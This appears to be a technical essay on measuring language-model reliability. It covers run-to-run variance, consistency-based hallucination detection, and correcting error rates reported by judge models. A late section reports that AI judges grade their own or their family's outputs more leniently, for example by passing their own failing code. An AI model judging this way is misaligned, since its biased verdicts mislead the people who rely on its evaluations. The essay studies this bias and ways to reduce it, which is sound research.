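A single run can be enough to score a model on a large test. AA-Omniscience, the test of 6,000 factual questions that deducts points for wrong answers, uses only one. To justify this, Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models, and each model's score had a standard deviation below 0.005. They must mean a scale from −1 to 1, because one changed answer can move the score by more than 0.005 on the published scale from −100 to 100. On the published scale, the standard deviation is therefore less than half a point, which is small compared with most differences between models.

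Readers can infer almost nothing about single answers from the standard deviation of the score. If a model flipped a coin between a right and a wrong answer on 900 of the 6,000 questions, and never changed its other answers, the standard deviation would be exactly half a point. A user who asked one of those 900 questions twice would get one right and one wrong answer half the time, yet the overall score would barely change between runs.

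### What to report

A report should identify the model version, the provider, the settings, the number of questions and runs, and the dates. The provider can affect the average score. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) found a small but statistically significant difference between two providers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with averages of 83.3% and 84.0% over 90 runs. Settings can affect the average as well as the variation. With one of the two programs that Bjarnason and colleagues used to run DeepSWE-preview, the model solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero.

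The report should also give an interval and state what it covers. Suppose five runs of the erratic model score 54%, 57%, 60%, 63% and 66%. The average is 60% and the standard deviation s is 4.7 points. A 95% confidence interval for the model's true average on these questions is 60 ± 2.78 × s / √5, or 54% to 66%. The 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. A colleague who plans to repeat the whole experiment needs a wider range. For n runs now and n′ runs later, Blackwell and colleagues use a prediction interval:

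average ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′)

where t is the same kind of multiplier, here 2.78. For another five runs this gives 52% to 68%, and for a single new run 46% to 74%.

Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the interval is narrow enough. At temperature zero with a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three runs to get an interval one point wide. But their models gave one-word answers about compass directions, and agents would usually need more runs. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow is also risky, since three runs can have similar scores by chance.

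Finally, the evaluator should report how often the runs agree on each question, preferably as the share of pairs of runs that agree, and give pass^k with its k. For the erratic model, which averages 60%, this would show that two runs agree on 52% of questions and that all five are right on 8%. If the evaluator also publishes the result of every run on every question, others can calculate any of these measures and compare a new model on the same questions.

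## Does disagreement between runs reveal unsupported content?

Variation between runs makes scores less certain, but it can also help a tester find errors. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned well, but may invent a different detail each time if it is guessing. A tester can therefore look for invented claims without a leaflet, a search engine or an answer key, by asking the same question several times. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025), consistent outputs were more often correct on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries.

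### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a test with three steps:

1. The model writes an answer at temperature zero.
2. It answers the same request 20 more times at a temperature of 1.
3. A judge model compares each sentence of the first answer with each new answer, and decides whether the new answer supports it.

A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 of the 20 new answers don't support the sentence "The barrier is 240 metres long", that sentence scores 0.7. Four other versions of the test replace the judge with a different method of comparison, such as a natural language inference model.

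In the original trial of SelfCheckGPT, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over all thresholds. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 87.5. But flagging sentences at random would already score 73.0, because so many contained errors.

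A harder task was to find the wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2 on this task, compared with 29.7 for random flagging. The score rose to 65.3 when the judge read the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 new answers.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, measure how widely the meanings of the answers are spread. Their method also has three steps:

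1. The model answers a question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "1987" and "It opened in 1987" share a group.
3. The program computes the entropy of the groups' shares.

If pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a chatbot gives the Carrow Sands barrier's opening year as 1987 six times, 1978 three times and 1990 once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers fall into one group, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ in meaning, it is ln 10, or 2.30. (This is the "discrete" version, which needs only the text of the answers. The full version also uses token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well.)

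Each question gets a single entropy value, which applies to all its answers. In this example the barrier did open in 1987, so six of the ten answers are right, but a tester who rejects all answers to questions with entropy above 0.5 nats will reject those six too.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models from 2023. The average AUROC was 0.79, meaning that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in about 79% of pairs. It was 0.69 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.70 for asking the model to judge its own answer.

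### Errors that every run repeats

If a model learned the length of the barrier from the council's misprinted leaflet, it may answer "240 metres" in all ten runs, with an entropy of 0, just as if it had learned the correct length. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, writes that agreement "supplies no independent witness", because every answer comes from the same model.

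Farquhar and colleagues try to detect "confabulations", which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed could change them. This excludes errors that a model repeats every time, which NIST's definition of "confabulation" also covers.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the wrong answer the model gives at temperature zero. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this trend continues, comparing runs will reveal a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

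Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy at or near 0 and hardly any right answer can score lower. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. The AUROC of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86.

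Estimates of how common these errors are depend on how strictly researchers define agreement. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B produced identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. *Semantic Energy* (2025) instead reports the error rate among answers that had the same meaning in every run, which was nearly half in some datasets.

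Kalai and colleagues had leading models abstain when two answers to the same question disagreed. Based on a rough estimate from the published scores, this removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining errors were missed mostly because the model had given the same wrong answer twice.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also rephrased the questions and varied the instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the wrong answers, at least one attempt produced the right answer. For 36% none did, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty. The 36% may include cases where the model gave a different wrong answer each time, so it isn't the share of repeated errors. A typical question in the 62% group got a right answer in only 13% to 17% of the rephrased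 attempts, so these errors aren't necessarily easy to correct.

When one of the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know", the share of errors that they never corrected or hedged fell from 36% to 4%. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of those that remained. (Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations", which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word.)

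The kind of question also affects how often answers change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 older open models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, for example with the options in a different order. The models mostly repeated their errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but changed their answers much more often on Med-HALT, a medical test.

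Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors detect consistency rather than correctness, but their results are less clear-cut. They compared four detectors on three tests. Scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 detector-test combinations, and between right and wrong answers in six, none of them on TruthfulQA. The detectors therefore seem to provide some information about correctness, except where a model has learned a popular mistake.

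### Agreement and correctness on multiple-choice tests

Agreement is easy to measure on multiple-choice tests, because two answers either name the same letter or they don't. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, a paper at the AAAI conference, asked open models each question ten times and called an answer consistent if at least nine runs gave the same letter. These are some of the results on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge with four options per question:

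| Model and temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Average accuracy | Accuracy when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 0.3 | 43% | 10% | 59% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B, 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 43% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 81% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 83% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 82% | 88% |

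At a temperature of 0.3, the small model's consistent answers were right 81% of the time, compared with 59% for all its answers, so consistency was a useful sign of correctness. It was almost useless for Llama 3.3 70B at the same temperature, because that model was consistent on 98% of the questions, including nearly all of those it got wrong.

On this test, a higher temperature made agreement between runs a better sign that an answer was right, but it also made agreement less common. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B was right 94% of the time when its answers were consistent, but they were consistent on only 11% of the questions.

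On MedQA, a medical test with five options per question, consistent answers were sometimes less accurate. At a temperature of 0.7, BioMistral-7B answered 33% of all questions correctly, but only 20% of those it answered consistently. A model that always chose the same letter would also score about 20%, so some of the agreement may come from a bias toward one letter.

One result looks like a grading error. At a temperature of 0.3, the original Llama 7B gave consistent answers to about 250 MedQA questions, but none were marked correct. Random guessing would have got about 50 right, so the grading program may have counted unreadable replies as agreement.

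### When the right answers differ

Disagreement can also be harmless. If a user asks for the name of a town with a flood barrier, ten runs can give ten different correct towns, and the entropy will be 2.30 nats. An ambiguous question such as "When did the barrier open?" has the same effect, because it could refer to the ceremony or to the day the barrier first held back a flood. Grouping by meaning removes differences in wording, but it doesn't show whether two different answers are both right. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticises semantic entropy for treating different valid answers as uncertainty.

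Answers that differ only in detail can also raise the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some runs answered "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups. An even split between two such groups gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, although no answer contradicts another.

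In a later experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which groups two answers if one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in one group, but it can also group answers that conflict. "1987" and "1983" are both compatible with "the 1980s", though not with each other. If the program compares each new answer only with the first one in a group, as in the standard method, the result depends on the order of the answers. If "the 1980s" comes first, all three answers share a group and the entropy is 0, but if "1987" comes first, "1983" starts a second group.

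### Long answers and long reasoning

Two long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025), the number of groups rose with average answer length (rank correlation 0.83). Once every answer has its own group, the discrete entropy of ten answers is always 2.30, so it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. According to *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), most such methods can't score the claims in a long answer without adaptation.

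Regenerating each sentence doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues considered doing so for biographies, but found that one run might describe a person's family where another described the person's profession. Instead, they had a model split each biography into claims and write six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. The original model answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over its six questions.

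The method was tested on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. It detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of its errors came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

Checking whether each sampled answer entails a claim may be enough. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that this worked at least as well as more complex scoring. They also found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

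An error early in a long answer can make later errors look consistent. If a chatbot has already written that the barrier opened in 1978, it may keep adding the same false details to fit that date. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) used four Qwen3 models to compare the first unsupported claim in each series with those that directly followed it. The later claims had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy, and there were almost four times as many of them (10,900 against 2,858).

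The smallest model accounts for much of that imbalance. It made six later claims for every first one, while the largest of the four, with 8 billion parameters, made about two. The comparison also leaves out supported claims. If their entropy falls later in an answer too, a detector could still tell them from unsupported ones.

Reasoning models can reach the same final answer in different ways, so comparing only their answers can miss errors. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of four runs named New York City but relied on different false claims. The paper's method, RACE, adds three other scores to the entropy of the answers. One measures how often other runs contradict the steps behind the main answer. Counting contradictions is better than counting differences, since two sound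 arguments can use different steps. The researchers report that RACE detected errors better than earlier methods, for both reasoning models and ordinary ones.

### The cost of asking again

Generating and comparing repeated answers takes a lot of computing. For the 150 claims in the biography test, GPT-4 produced 2,700 extra answers. SelfCheckGPT needs 20 extra answers per passage, and the judge made about 38,000 comparisons in the original trial. *Decoding Memories* (2025) identifies the amount of computing as the main obstacle to such methods.

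The simplest way to reduce the computation needed is to use fewer answers. When Manakul and colleagues used four answers instead of 20, the correlation between their scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. But in *IUQ* (2026), which scores the claims in long answers, using more answers gave more accurate results.

A tester can also stop early. Pinhanez and colleagues require nine of ten runs to agree, so a question fails as soon as three runs have given three different answers.

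Testers can also replace the extra runs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it produces a single answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024 as a way to get a similar signal with less computation. Testers need access to the model's activations to use them, which providers of closed models rarely allow. Like the method it replaces, such a probe misses errors that the model always repeats. The better it predicts semantic entropy, the more reliably it will give these errors a low score.

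Tan and colleagues therefore added a second model, which reads the first model's answer once while a probe examines the second model's activations. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A second model can help because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The second model would be less likely to catch an error in the length of the Carrow Sands barrier if it had learned from the same misprinted leaflet.

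## How far do the checkers' own errors distort the results?

Nearly every rate of unsupported claims in the studies above comes from a judge model. These models miss some unsupported claims and wrongly flag some supported ones. The errors cancel out only when the true rate has one particular value, so the measured rate is usually too high or too low.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. The table shows what it reports for 1,000 claims:

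| True rate | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 10.8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 14% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 26% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50% |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 74% |

The judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. It also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer cuts the true rate from 5% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 14% to 10.8%. At a true rate of 5%, about two thirds of the flags are wrong.

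A very low measured error rate rules out frequent false alarms. OpenAI measured a rate of 0.7% for gpt-5-thinking on LongFact's concept questions, so its grader can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.7% of the correct claims. But it could have missed any number of wrong claims.

### Correcting the rate

If a tester knows how often the judge makes each error, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let r be the true rate, m the measured rate, s the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. Then

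m = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Subtracting f from both sides gives m − f = (s − f) × r, so

r = (m − f) / (s − f)

Correcting the measured 14% gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models.

The correction gives a negative result if the measured rate is below f. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrongly matched about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs of review comments, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the measured share was below 3.2%. The correction also doesn't help when a judge flags nothing, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions. The same paper estimates that, for a judge that catches only about a fifth of defects,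 a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, though it gives this range only as an order of magnitude.

Testers can learn s and f only from claims whose correct labels they know, which usually means a sample that people have labelled. The sample adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

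variance = [m(1 − m)/n + r² × s(1 − s)/u + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/v] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of claims the judge assessed, and u and v are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the labelled sample. A tester can easily shrink the first term by giving the judge more claims, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. A poor judge magnifies all three terms because its s − f is small.

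Someone with human labels could also ignore the judge and count the unsupported claims in the sample. The next table compares the standard errors when people label 200 random claims and the judge from the example reads an unlimited number:

| Method | True rate 5% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Count the human labels | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Correct the judge's rate | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
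| Combine the two | 1.3 points | 2.1 points |

At a true rate of 5%, the corrected judge gives a worse estimate than the 200 labels alone. Under Lee and colleagues' condition, this judge beats plain counting only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to do so on an easier test.

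The last row uses PPI++, a method that starts from the human count and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on all the claims and its rate on the labelled sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse.

### When the judge treats two models differently

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can badly distort comparisons, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

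The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The equivalent of s − f was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so a shared correction didn't fit either model. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead three times too large. A tester comparing models therefore needs labelled claims from each one, which removes much of the saving from using a judge.

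### How well do judges agree with people?

Fan and colleagues checked the judge in HALLUHARD, their test of long conversations, against two postgraduate students. The students spent about ten hours on ten answers, which contained a little over 120 claims. The researchers also tried two other checkers on these claims:

| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
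| HALLUHARD's judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's web search with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

A consensus of two people is a steadier standard than either person alone, so the judge's 97.0% on references doesn't mean it checks them better than a person does. On content, the observed agreement of 87.9% is based on 120 claims, so the true figure could be from about 81% to 93%, and the real uncertainty is greater because claims from the same answer resemble one another. The judge's lead over SAFE on content is about seven claims. All ten answers were about research, so the check provides no evidence about law or medicine.

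The agreement rate also combines false alarms and misses. The judge and the students disagreed on the content of about 15 claims. The judge overstated the failure rate by about 12 points if all 15 were false alarms, or understated it by as much if all were misses. The correction formula requires a separate count of each.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report correlations instead for DeepTRACE, their audit of search and research systems. GPT-5's verdicts on whether a source supports a statement correlated with human labels at 0.62, and its ratings of how confident an answer sounds correlated at 0.72. Each figure comes from 100 items, so the true correlations could plausibly be from 0.48 to 0.73 for support and from 0.61 to 0.80 for confidence. If half the statements were supported and GPT-5 was equally likely to misjudge supported and unsupported ones, a correlation of 0.62 would mean that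 it was wrong about 19% of the time.

The judge's confidence ratings could also correlate perfectly with people's even if it rated every answer one point higher. Because DeepTRACE counts an answer as overconfident only if it gets the top rating of 5, that shift could make answers that people rated 4 count as overconfident. When the judge checks support, small errors can build up because a statement needs only one supporting source to pass. If the judge wrongly found support in 2% of sources, an unsupported statement compared with 30 sources would have a 45% chance of passing. The researchers treat the judge's results as descriptive, not as ground truth.

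### Are the human labels right?

These comparisons assume that people label claims correctly. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeepFact* by having PhD-level specialists check deep research reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were a hidden test with known answers. The researchers made most of these by planting an error in a real sentence, such as reversing cause and effect. Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

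The specialists misjudged 39% of the hidden claims, but 120 of those 143 claims contained planted errors, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary claims. Rejecting every claim would have been right 84% of the time, so the specialists must have accepted many of the planted errors. If they also accepted every supported claim, they caught 53% of the errors. In these reports, 27% of claims are normally unsupported, and with that mix the same catch rate would give an accuracy of about 87%.

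Missed errors of this kind would make the correction formula less reliable. When a judge rightly flags a claim that the human labeller wrongly accepted, the tester records a false alarm. This makes the estimate of f too high, which can make the corrected rate too low.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to make the labels revisable, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A checking agent assesses every claim in the current set.
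2. Where it disagrees with the existing label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two justifications and changes the label if the agent's is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

After three such rounds with increasingly strong agents, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. In the first round, they adopted the agent's verdict in 80% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. They kept their own verdict in 83% of the cases where the agent was wrong and they had been right. But because an agent doesn't challenge labels it agrees with, the audit corrected none of the errors that specialist and agent shared, which affected 11% of the hidden claims.

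The labels can also drift towards the models' verdicts, since every revision starts from a model's argument. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan a new expert audit whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels. The hidden claims provide some protection because their answers are fixed. But DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, was the agent in the last two rounds and then came first on the labels it had helped to revise, which may account for some of its lead.

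### Sources the judge cannot read

Paywalls, dead links and unreadable files can also make a supported statement look unsupported. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not extract the text from about 15% of the web addresses, and excluded those sources from calculations that required the text. A statement whose only support was behind a paywall would probably count as unsupported. HALLUHARD's judge handles this better because it flags technical failures separately. It could not open the links from Gemini's search tool, so Fan and colleagues did not test Gemini with search.

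How much this matters depends on the checker. Huang and colleagues ran several on the same claims, and their published figures allow a rough calculation of the rate each would have reported:

| Checker | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Unsupported rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 59% | 20% | 67% |
| GPT-Researcher | 1% | 78% | 9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 12% | 23% | 37% |

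About 39% of the claims were labelled unsupported. Huang and colleagues note that snippet-based checkers such as SAFE often default to "unsupported" when the search fails. The scoring also puts SAFE at a disadvantage, because a whole sentence fails if any of its atomic claims fails. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that the team used as a checker, tends to count a page as support if it is on the right topic.

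Some errors arise because the software loses the evidence or the claim. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, examined 221 selected cases from their own system and found that in 118 the system had cut out the passage with the answer before the model saw it. A repaired version kept the passage every time. In OpenBioRQ, the test built on unsolved biomedical questions, Jeong found that a bug had reduced about 11% of the claims to fragments of references. The judge recorded no support for these because there was nothing to assess, and Jeong had to extract and judge the claims again. Reading only abstracts seems to have mattered less, since a check of 149 citations against the full text gave a failure rate of 16.1%, close to the original 15.9%.

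Testers can show how much unreadable sources affect the results by separately counting the claims that cite them. If 70 of 100 claims have support, 15 do not and 15 cite pages that the judge can't open, then between 15% and 30% of the claims are unsupported, assuming the judge makes no other errors.

### Do judges agree with each other?

Judges may also apply different standards. Jeong first asked judge models to score answers on a few abstract qualities. The rank correlation between judges was only 0.35, where 1 means that they put the answers in the same order. Jeong then had a strong model write five to eight specific criteria for each question and fixed them before any grading began. For a question about whether a certain kind of therapy can slow Alzheimer's disease, an answer had to acknowledge that no such therapy had entered a trial, and had to avoid calling any of them proven. Each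 criterion has a weight w from 1 to 3, and the judge gives a verdict v of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met):

score = Σ (w × v) / Σ w

The correlation between judges rose to 0.82 with the fixed checklist. This shows that the judges now apply the same criteria, but the criteria could still be wrong. No medical expert has yet checked the scores. The model that wrote the checklists also drew on model-written reference answers, and about 74% of the citations in those answers did not support their claims.

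Jeong's citation check also shows that consistent judgments are not necessarily correct. Two judge models from different families agreed fairly well on which citations failed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.755 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In a preliminary check, people without medical expertise agreed less with the judges, with a kappa of 0.29 or 0.51 depending on the comparison, and flagged fewer citations than the judges did.

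### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge may be more lenient towards models from its own developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* by comparing how different judges rated the same model's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four model families in the study scored higher with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and the difference persisted when the researchers controlled for human ratings of quality.

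The judges in that study picked the better of two answers, and in 55.4% of cases they picked a different winner when the order was reversed. Checking one claim at a time avoids that problem, but judges can still favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used yes-or-no criteria that a program can verify, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code it had written itself as failing code from an unrelated model. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were still correct, so these errors were rare. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges from several model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

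Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may be repeated misunderstanding, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it again when grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a judge's leniency towards its own wrong answers with its leniency towards equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability. Hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer would not correct a misunderstanding, and in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8% of the bias. Whether the cause is favouritism or misunderstanding, the tester's measured error rate is too low for models from the judge's own family.

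A judge's preference for models from its own family could affect the main citation studies, since HALLUHARD and DeepTRACE both use OpenAI models to judge OpenAI's systems alongside others. In OpenBioRQ, the GLM-5.1 judge was stricter than Claude Opus 4.7 on citations from Qwen3.6 (20.2% failures against 13.0%) and DeepSeek-V4 (13.1% against 7.6%). It was more lenient only on GLM-5.1's own citations (56.7% against 64.9%). That fits family preference, but it could also be chance, because the test included only 97 citations from GLM-5.1.

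### What makes a reported rate credible?

A credible report gives readers enough information to redo the correction. For the invented judge, it might read: "The judge flagged 14% of 2,000 claims. People labelled another 400, chosen at random. In that second sample, the judge flagged 18 of the 20 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 38 of the 380 supported ones. The corrected rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 9%." Readers can't tell whether the 14% is too high or too low if the report gives only that figure, or adds only that the judge and people agreed on 90% of the labelled claims.

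The report should also explain how the testers checked the human labels, for instance by mixing in unmarked claims whose correct labels they already knew. It should also give the number of sources the judge couldn't read. If the judge belongs to the same family as a tested model, the testers can use a second judge from another family to check whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

Fiedler's checklist for such reports also includes the checker's error rates for each model compared, and a statement of which sources of random variation the interval covers. If the error rates are high or differ between models, Fiedler advises testers to make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
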